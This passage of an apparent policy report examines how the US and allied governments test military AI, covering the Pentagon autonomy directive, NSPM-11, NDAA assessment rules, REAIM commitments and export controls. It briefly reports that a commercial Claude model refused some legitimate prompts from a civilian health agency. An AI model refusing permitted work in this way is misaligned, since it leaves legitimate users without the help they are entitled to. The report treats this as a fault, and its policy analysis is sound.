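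If few or no weapons went through the process under the 2012 text, the exemptions may have covered everything the Pentagon wanted to build, its autonomous projects may not have reached formal development, or the process may have discouraged people. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders saw the old directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. Scharre adds that it was unclear whom to ask for a review or how to find out whether a weapon needed one. The 2023 revision set up a working group to advise on both questions and requires acquisition staff to record why they consider a weapon exempt.

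Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, defended it as a clarification and "not a major policy change". He said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon and was meant to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some additions, including further design limits and review requirements, but considered the revision a missed opportunity because the Pentagon had kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous.

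This disagreement is largely about what the directive is for. Human Rights Watch wants rules that keep some weapons out of use, while Horowitz was trying to make a review procedure work. A clear procedure is better than one that nobody knows how to start, but only the Pentagon can tell whether the procedure has improved or stopped a weapon. Publishing the number of reviews, and how many ended in refusal or a waiver, would reveal much less than publishing details of individual weapons, which are understandably kept secret because they could help an enemy.

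### The update ordered in 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have missed the deadline or kept the new text secret. The 2023 version is therefore the latest whose contents are public.

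The memorandum gives little indication of what should change. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which is to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment and to require rigorous testing. An update could satisfy that policy by shortening the senior reviews or by adding tests for AI.

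Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, worried that the Pentagon would weaken its safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops, and that an enemy might trick the weapons into doing so to turn allies against the United States. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not mention. Horowitz was less concerned, telling NOTUS that the 2023 text could cover new technology and that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

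The reviewers may soon have more work. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build them quickly and in large numbers. Many of these systems will presumably be exempt from senior review because they are semi-autonomous or unarmed, but the semi-autonomous ones will still need tests.

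### The Senate's proposals

Congress could write some of the directive's requirements into law, so that the Pentagon could not remove them by itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill. The draft had support from both parties and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

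The draft would write the existing review process into law, along with test criteria. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to share incident reports and details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The incident reports would address one of the directive's main weaknesses, because Congress could see how weapons had performed after approval.

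The draft would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to select nuclear targets. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That rule goes beyond the directive because it covers planning as well as weapons. But NOTUS points out that the draft does not explain which levels are appropriate, so an officer who only glanced at each plan might comply.

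Testing also depends on money and staff. The committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

In mid-June the bill had not reached the Senate floor. The House writes its own version, and both chambers must agree on a single text, so the provisions could still change or be dropped. The Senate committee's draft also called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems. At the end of November, the Pentagon was still preparing for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation for its new command.

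### A model in a weapon and a model advising a commander

Suppose the Pentagon buys form (b) of the example model, the version made for a defence ministry. What the directive requires depends on where the model does its work:

1. The model controls armed drones and chooses their targets. It is part of an autonomous weapon system, so the whole combination needs testing and, unless an exemption or waiver applies, both senior reviews.
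2. The model is built into a drone's control system and points out vehicles, but the operator selects which ones to attack. The weapon is semi-autonomous, so it needs testing but no senior review.
3. The model runs at headquarters, where it ranks the same vehicles from the same footage and proposes a strike. An officer chooses the targets and sends the order to a separate weapon. The software is probably not a weapon system, in which case the directive does not require anyone to test it.

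The difference in treatment between the drone and the headquarters is hard to justify by what the model does. The directive lists pointing out and ranking targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. At headquarters, a mistake in the ranking could affect hundreds of strikes.

One reason to treat systems that recommend targets differently from weapons is that headquarters staff should have time to check a recommendation, but may be unable to correct a munition after launch. This reason is weaker when staff work very fast. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, or more than 40 an hour. Many officers would have shared the work, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. NOTUS also describes a mistaken American strike on an Iranian girls' school, reportedly caused by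 outdated data that labelled it a military facility. The article does not establish that Claude recommended the school, but the case shows the limits of testing only weapons, because a missile that passes every test will still destroy the wrong building if someone gives it the wrong target.

Just Security raises a related objection, that it is unclear where the directive places AI agents used for "agentic warfare", a term used by the company Scale AI. These agents would go beyond analysing information to planning, testing and carrying out actions in several steps, and they would offer commanders possible courses of action. How the directive classifies them probably depends on the last step before an attack. If the agents assign targets to drones that then attack without an operator choosing the targets, the agents and drones together look like an autonomous weapon system. But if an officer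 approves a list of 200 targets with one click, the drones are attacking targets that "an operator" has selected, even though the agents did nearly all the selecting.

Extending the senior reviews to everything that informs a strike would overwhelm the few officials who conduct them. The Pentagon could instead apply only the directive's testing rules to software that nominates targets or proposes strikes. Testers would measure how often the software is wrong and whether officers notice its errors before anyone relies on it in a war.

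The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it doesn't require the developers of the public service (form a) or the downloadable weights (form c) to test anything. It would apply if American forces built either form into a weapon, but the tests would cover only that weapon.

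## Do defence departments test the general-purpose models they buy?

The Pentagon tests at least one of the general-purpose models it buys, Anthropic's Claude, before using a new version. It checks whether the model works reliably and securely for American missions. No published American rule now requires the department to test what the same model could do for an enemy or an armed group.

### How the Pentagon tests Claude

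The best public account comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought against the department in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts neither side disputed. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers and a real counterpart to form (b) of the example model. After Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Engineers cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so every improvement requires replacing the whole model.

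Before the department approves a replacement model for operational use, it and the cloud companies that host the model run security tests and independent evaluations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. This process partly solves the problem that updates pose for weapons reviews, because a new version cannot enter use without being examined.

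The court relied on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. The court's account of the testing covers only Claude and doesn't include the tasks, the pass mark or whether the department has ever rejected a model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks, but the court had no reason to examine how the department tests those products.

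The order also describes an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. The commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Such a refusal is a fault for a buyer with a legitimate job to do, but it may be the right response when someone is testing what strangers can get out of the model.

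### The assessment framework that Congress ordered

Congress wants a common standard for these tests. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) is part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets much of American defence policy. It creates a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard assessment framework for AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, documentation of how developers built the models, and compliance with ethical principles. The deadlines are:

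- **1 June 2026:** set up the team.
- **1 January 2027:** choose organisations within the department to lead on particular uses of AI.
- **1 June 2027:** finish the framework.
- **1 January 2028:** finish assessing every "major" AI system.

The act sets no minimum score for passing an assessment, and the team will decide how thorough each assessment should be based on the risk of the intended use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find this flexibility understandable because Congress would struggle to keep technical standards up to date. But they object that the act doesn't define terms such as "governance structures". They also doubt that the timetable suits the technology. Developers release new models many times a year, so the department may have replaced some of today's models before the first required assessments are complete.

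A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year and it is part of, or materially affects, a sensitive information system. Systems still in research or testing don't count. A tool that 40 officers use to plan air strikes could therefore escape the compulsory assessment, while a human resources assistant with thousands of users might need one. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have very few users. The number of users is a poor guide to how many people a bad strike plan could kill, although it is a reasonable guide to how far an administrative error would spread.

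The framework must also explain how the Pentagon can use assessments by other agencies. These could include results from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, on whether a model helps with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. But the act doesn't require anyone to produce such results.

According to Lawfare, section 6603 of the act also requires intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* applies the agencies' AI policies to publicly available models they host in classified settings.

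### A committee on future AI, and the 2027 bill

Section 1535 of the 2026 act comes closer to covering how AI could help an enemy. It orders the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, will develop and propose how the department should evaluate and govern it. It must also study how adversaries might develop and use such systems, and suggest ways to counter them.

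The department had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, whose report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of the committee by 30 June, though the act does not require the department to announce it. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it may hold only three or four meetings before it reports. It could recommend testing what current models would give an adversary, but the act calls for analysis and policy, not tests of particular models.

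The bill for 2027 may add to these duties. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). An earlier subcommittee draft had sections on a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and on a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. By July, the House and Senate drafts also dealt with competition in AI procurement, the use of AI agents at scale and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Pentagon would learn from incident reports how models failed after purchase, which earlier tests cannot fully predict.

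### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Its policy has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build or customise models where commercial products don't suit.
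- **Assurance:** make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously.
- **Accountability:** keep commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and do not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The memorandum's assurance provisions require agencies to implement "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to protect the confidentiality, integrity, reliability and availability of their systems. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. By 3 October 2026, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard testing methods for White House review. By 3 September, officials were to draw up a plan for more computing power, including an AI test range for national security uses if Congress provides the money. The memorandum leaves the choice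 of tests to the agencies, though a test range would be a good place to measure how well a model finds vehicles or coordinates drones.

The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's approval. Claude Gov seems to meet this requirement, since Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivering it. An ordinary online service like form (a) would have difficulty, because its developer can close accounts and replace the model overnight. The rule protects a unit from losing its software during an operation, but it also means that a developer who discovers a serious flaw after delivery cannot withdraw the model and has to persuade the government to act.

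The heads of the relevant agencies must, as far as the law allows, direct the termination of contracts involving a company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, even if it is only a subcontractor. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, for reasons such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern. The provision is clearly aimed at suppliers that insist on controlling how the military uses their products, but its wording would also cover a supplier that keeps delivering unreliable models.

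### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 replaced both NSM-25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance included the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which listed nine prohibited uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless it had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw its use. Under that rule, an officer could not have asked an untested version of the example model how many civilians were likely to be in a building. The framework also prohibited using AI to remove humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

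| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026), public text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list of nine | No comparable list; rules out censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Tests before the government uses AI | Realistic tests and a risk assessment for "high-impact" uses, with independent evaluation where practicable | Rigorous testing of AI systems generally, by methods that agencies were to write |
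| Tests of how a model could help an attacker | Voluntary tests for developers' models, some of them classified | None ordered |
| Waivers | From testing and other safeguards, for up to a year, renewable; public count each year | From contract termination, for up to a year; reported to the White House |

In its fact sheet, the administration calls NSM-25 outdated and says it slowed adoption with "ideological mandates". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the new memorandum for supporting constitutional rights in words only. On testing for the government's own use, the change is smaller than either side suggests. Both presidents required tests, and NSPM-11 ordered a further policy on national security systems that may restore some detail. The loss of the specific prohibitions matters more, because a general duty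 to test "rigorously" is easier to satisfy than a rule against using untested AI for a named task. Removing a prohibition does not make a use lawful, however, and the law of war still applies to a strike based on a careless casualty estimate.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) treated testing what a model could do for an attacker as a separate job from deciding what to buy. It told the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. These would examine whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on chemical or biological weapons, or behave maliciously on its own. The National Security Agency was to build classified tests for cyber threats. The Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats, including tests of models that its staff had fine-tuned to perform better.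 The agency that wanted to use a model, not the institute, was responsible for judging whether it suited the government's own security work.

NSM-25 also required agencies that ran safety tests to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, and the institute would tell the developer about serious dangers. The list of risks did not include conventional weapons, but the institute could add others, and the TRAINS taskforce named conventional military capabilities a month later.

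The president's order for classified tests at agencies other than CAISI is no longer in force, and the public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent. CAISI can still run voluntary tests under the Commerce Department's instructions. NSPM-11 directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI that threatens the United States, and offers American companies joint exercises to help protect their technology from theft.

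### Who may limit what the military does with a model

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language cannot forbid a military use that the law permits. The strategy also calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

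Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about who may set such limits. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Hegseth answered that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. In August the Californian court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the company did not meet the legal definition of such a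 risk. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting under a different statute, by two votes to one, as Morse (2026) recounts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse still expected the court to agree. Neither ruling lets a company impose its terms on the Pentagon, which the Californian court described as free to choose its suppliers, though a company that objects to "any lawful use" can still decline to sell.

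Anthropic would in any case have had to trust the department to follow the two limits, which existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them or checking compliance.

The same strategy puts pressure on testing. It calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the department's programme managers, presents this demand for wartime speed alongside the binding duties in the 2026 act. The board cannot waive the act's assessment framework, because Congress put it in a statute,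 but that protection has little practical effect until the framework is ready.

Thirty days may be long enough to test a model. Testers can automate a large set of prompts and run it on a new model in hours. Trials with real officers, which would show whether they notice the model's mistakes, take longer and are the tests most likely to be dropped when the deadline is tight.

### NATO, Britain and the European Defence Agency

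NATO and European rules also start from the intended use. Under the principles of responsible use that NATO allies adopted in 2021, each AI application should have an explicit, well-defined use case, and allies should test its safety, security and robustness within that use case throughout its life. The principles are political commitments, so no court enforces them.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a more detailed policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), whose directive part is mandatory for the ministry's staff. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks, and check throughout a system's life that it is safe and meets their needs. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper that governments don't have to follow. It recommends common approaches to standards, testing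 and human oversight in defence, which the EU's AI Act excludes.

A "well-defined use case" is easy to specify for a missile's targeting sensor but harder for a chatbot on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which is meant for three million military and civilian staff under Hegseth's strategy. Testers can check a few dozen common tasks, but staff will also use the chatbot for tasks that nobody tested.

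### What a buyer's test leaves out

Suppose a defence ministry is considering buying form (b) of the example model. Its testers measure how many vehicles the model finds, whether it leaks secrets, and whether officers catch its errors. The ministry would treat a high score as a reason to buy, although the same score would be alarming if an enemy stole the weights. The ministry's test has no threshold above which good performance counts as a danger.

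The two kinds of test also need different users and different versions of the model. The ministry's analysts already know what a disguised tank looks like, so their results are little evidence of how much the model would help an untrained group. The ministry tests the model with its own instructions and security controls, which an armed group running form (c) would not have. An army with proper missiles also has no procurement reason to ask whether the model could help someone guide a homemade rocket.

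Some results from testing a model for purchase would also help assess how it could be misused. If a model reliably finds vehicles in the ministry's images, it can probably find them in an enemy's images too. Defence departments are also well suited to testing military capabilities for misuse because they have officers, ranges and secret data. But under the American rules now public, a department that learned something alarming while testing a model for purchase would have no specific duty to tell CAISI or the developer.

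The Pentagon may be doing more than it discloses. NSPM-11 and NSM-25 both called for a classified annex, and Hegseth's strategy has one. Agencies may classify the standard testing methods, and the evaluations of Claude are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the department tests how much its models would help an enemy, which conventional weapons any such tests cover, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a purchase. The results may have to stay secret, but the subjects of the tests are less sensitive, and the TRAINS announcement publicly listed its own.

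## What have states promised about testing military AI?

Dozens of governments have promised to test military AI, but no court can enforce the documents containing those promises. The main documents are the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and the outcome documents of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They cover more than the UN talks on autonomous weapons because they include software that only advises a commander. But they concern how armed forces' own systems perform in planned uses, so tests that followed them would reveal little about what the same model could do for an armed group.

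### The Political Declaration

The US government presented the Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It published a revised version that November, when 45 other countries joined (Wang, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*). By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, and by October close to 60 had, the latest count available (DefenseScoop, 2024).

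The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (full text, Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) does not define "military AI capabilities". It describes AI as machines' ability to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or generating recommendations. An application may control a physical system or work "purely in the digital realm", so the example model qualifies whether it directs a drone or ranks targets on a screen. *The U.S. Department of Defense and AI* (Vergun, 2024), an article for the US Defense Department, explains that the term also includes decision-support systems.

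Four of the Declaration's ten measures matter most for testing:

- **Legal review.** States should take appropriate steps, "such as legal reviews", to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully.
- **Defined uses.** Each capability should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should design it for them.
- **Testing.** States should test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously within those uses and throughout the capability's life. If it learns or updates continuously, they should also make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.
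- **Stopping failures.** Safeguards should let forces detect and avoid unintended consequences and respond to unintended behaviour, for example by deactivating the system.

The legal measure is wider than Article 36, which covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare. It is also looser, because a state can take another "appropriate" step instead of a legal review. The testing measure sets no standard that a system must meet and doesn't require independent testing.

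### Does the United States still support the Declaration?

The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but it has stopped leading the work. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting in March 2024, where endorsing states planned three working groups. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. In July 2026 Vestner and Cleobury still described the American effort as suspended.

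The Trump administration's stated objection is to UN control of AI, and the Declaration is not a UN process. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI, American diplomats welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries. They called their country the "gold standard" for using AI and cited its policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, but not the Declaration. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The administration is evidently still willing to make political commitments about military AI, but agreeing to keep humans involved is not a commitment to test the software that advises them.

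The United States may also keep doing some of what the Declaration describes without supporting it diplomatically. The Pentagon's directive still requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing of AI systems.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits and organised the first with South Korea. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners take part. Each summit has produced a document that states can endorse. Over time, these documents have become more specific about testing but have lost support.

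The *REAIM Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), issued at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, warns that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage, while adopting it without enough "research, testing and assurance" could cause accidental harm. Assurance means building up evidence that a system is safe and does its job. The Call to Action proposes that states share lessons about reducing risk, but it does not commit them to any test. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (Just Security) counted 57 states that agreed to it, while the Dutch minister put the number above 60 (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). The United States and China both endorsed it. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

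In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States, supported the Blueprint for Action, which The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reprints. They committed to further discussions on measures such as "rigorous testing and evaluation" and continuous monitoring, and encouraged effective legal reviews. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that about 30 states that had sent representatives, including China, did not back the document. Just Security attributes China's main objection to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons, not to the provisions on testing.

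The Blueprint is also the only one of these texts to address what AI could help dangerous users do. It stresses the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorist groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. A separate paragraph, which isn't limited to those weapons, calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI capabilities. A government could cite that paragraph as a reason to test whether a model helps people build guided rockets. But the paragraph doesn't mention testing, and "AI capabilities in the military domain" more naturally describes an army's own systems than a public chatbot.

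**A Coruña, February 2026.** The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action* has the most detail on testing. It invites states to:

- write testing requirements into their policies, military doctrine and purchasing rules;
- certify systems where appropriate, against requirements proportionate to the benefits and risks;
- link each system to the use cases for which somebody has tested and validated it;
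- consider risk assessments before deployment and update them as systems and threats change;
- keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents.

The text also acknowledges that AI could advance faster than assurance methods. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. It includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

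In September 2025, before the third summit, an independent commission set up through the REAIM process published its recommendations, *Responsible by Design*. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the five main recommendations and finds that the Pathways document took up only two. None of the five singles out general-purpose models. Pathways left out the proposal for a permanent forum for dialogue, where states could have questioned each other about their testing between summits. Kenya plans to host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

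### Decision support, developers and checks

| | Covers decision-support systems? | What it expects of private developers | Reporting and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, through its broad description of AI | Nothing directly | States promise to release "appropriate information" on implementation; no checks |
| Call to Action, 2023 | In general terms, as AI that shapes decisions | To support responsible use and share good practices | Exchange of lessons; no checks |
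| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Yes, naming those for combat operations as high-impact | To take part in exchanges, "as appropriate" | Encourages exchange of information; no checks |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Yes; they should support human judgement, not replace it | To follow the recommendations that apply to them, and to address the design of user interfaces | Voluntary sharing where national security allows; no checks |

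The four texts cover decision-support systems, which policies on autonomous weapons can leave out. A headquarters system that ranks targets for an officer is outside the UN definition of an autonomous weapon and probably outside the Pentagon's directive, but a state that follows the Declaration should test it.

None of the texts binds a developer. The Call to Action recognises that AI is developed mainly in the civil sector, yet it asks companies only to share practices, and it allows for commercial secrets. The Declaration could affect suppliers indirectly, because it says defence staff should be able to audit a system's data sources, design procedures and documentation. A ministry that buys a model can meet that standard only if its contract requires the developer to hand over the records. Developers usually guard this information, so a ministry with little bargaining power might not get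 it.

The Declaration comes closest to a reporting duty, but it sets no deadline or format, and each state decides what is "appropriate" to release. A government could publish a page of principles, keep every test result secret, and plausibly consider its promise fulfilled. No one is responsible for checking whether the tests took place.

### Do voluntary promises change anything?

States can agree on non-binding promises faster than on treaties. The Declaration attracted almost 60 endorsers in less than two years, while the parties to the UN weapons convention took 13 years to agree to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. A promise without legal force is easier to sign because parliaments do not usually have to ratify it. It is also easier to extend to subjects on which a binding treaty would be contentious, such as decision support, and it can bring in states with very different armed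 forces. CNAS, an American think tank, noted in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that Libya and the Dominican Republic had joined the Declaration along with Britain and Japan. It expected the growing consensus to make military AI safer.

A small defence ministry may not know how to test a targeting system, but a larger ally could show it how. After the Seoul summit, South Korea held a regional consultation for governments to share updated national policies, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Declaration's working groups might have produced common test methods if they had continued.

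Sceptics can point to how easily that work stopped. The endorsing states had made no arrangement that survived a change of government in Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* describes a widening gap between diplomatic talks, which tend to emphasise risk, and armies' efforts to adopt AI. The United States, for example, still nominally endorses rigorous testing throughout a system's life, yet Hegseth's AI strategy calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of release. These positions don't necessarily conflict, but the Declaration gives other states no way to check whether they do.

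Some governments also worry that processes outside the UN could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive ones, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a review of diplomacy in 2025. But moving everything to the UN would have a drawback too. The United States stayed away from the UN's first exchange on military AI, in June 2026, according to Klare (2026), in *UN members discuss AI military domain*.

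There is little evidence of implementation, and most of it consists of meetings. National rules are harder to interpret because some predate the Declaration. Britain, which has endorsed all four texts, published its mandatory policy on military AI in November 2024. But the Pentagon's current directive is a month older than the Declaration, and NATO's principles on testing date from 2021. For these countries, the Declaration mostly restated existing policy. Its effect would be easier to see in a state that had no such policy before it signed. Many states may still not have one. Only 31 member states replied when the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI, compared with 73 states in an earlier exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on military AI than on autonomous weapons.

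I still expect the promises to have some value inside governments, because an official who wants money for a test can point to a commitment that the minister has signed. This effect is modest and would be hard to detect from outside.

### The ministry's version of the example model

If a country has endorsed the Declaration and the Pathways document, a ministry there would have to write down the intended uses of form (b) of the example model before buying it, as it would for a weapons review. "Support to operations" would be too vague to test. Under the Declaration, engineers should also have designed the system for its intended functions, which is hard to apply to a model whose abilities emerged from general training. The ministry could reply that the fine-tuning, the instructions and the controls around the model are the design.

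Much of the testing could be the same as for a weapons review. The ministry should repeat the tests for each replacement model, because the commitment lasts for the whole life of the capability. Under the Pathways approach, the earlier tests would not cover a new use, such as analysts using the system to write code for drones.

The commitment to detect and stop unintended behaviour is harder to meet. Turning the software off is simple, but it is hard to notice that a strike plan has ignored a nearby clinic, since the plan may look competent. The ministry would need officers with time to check plans against other information, and a record of past errors so that they know what to look for.

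A ministry that did all this would learn a lot about two of the model's abilities, and about the third if it approved coding as a use. But it would have no reason to test how much the model could help an armed group, because that is not one of its defined uses. The ministry might guard the weights more closely because of the Blueprint's paragraph on irresponsible actors, though guarding its copy would achieve little if the developer had already published similar weights as form (c).

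## Can export controls govern a model's military capabilities?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They bind companies, unlike the political declarations on military AI. Governments use them largely to keep military advantages from rival states, and they can stop an American developer from sending model weights to the Russian army. But none of the main American or EU export rules now requires a developer to find out what its model could do in a war, and most of them stop applying once the developer publishes the weights.

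### Lists, end uses and end users

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Many of its rules depend on a list that describes items by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a classification number. A list entry therefore creates a capability-based obligation. For example, a chip above a certain processing speed needs a licence for export to some countries even if the buyer is a hospital.

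Other rules depend on who the buyer is or what they will do with an item. These rules can cover items that are not on any list, including ordinary software, if the exporter has "knowledge" of a restricted use or user. A company cannot avoid them by deliberately not asking about the use or user. BIS can also notify a company that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

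An exporter has to examine an item to know whether it matches an entry on a control list, so an entry for AI models could create a duty to assess them. An end-use rule only requires the exporter to examine the customer, so a developer could comply by refusing to supply the Russian army, without knowing whether its model can detect tanks.

### The control on model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a short-lived US export-control list entry for models, numbered 4E091, in January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the scale at which California's later safety law also applies. Sending such weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused except for the United States' 18 closest partners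 in the scheme, such as Britain and Japan. Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

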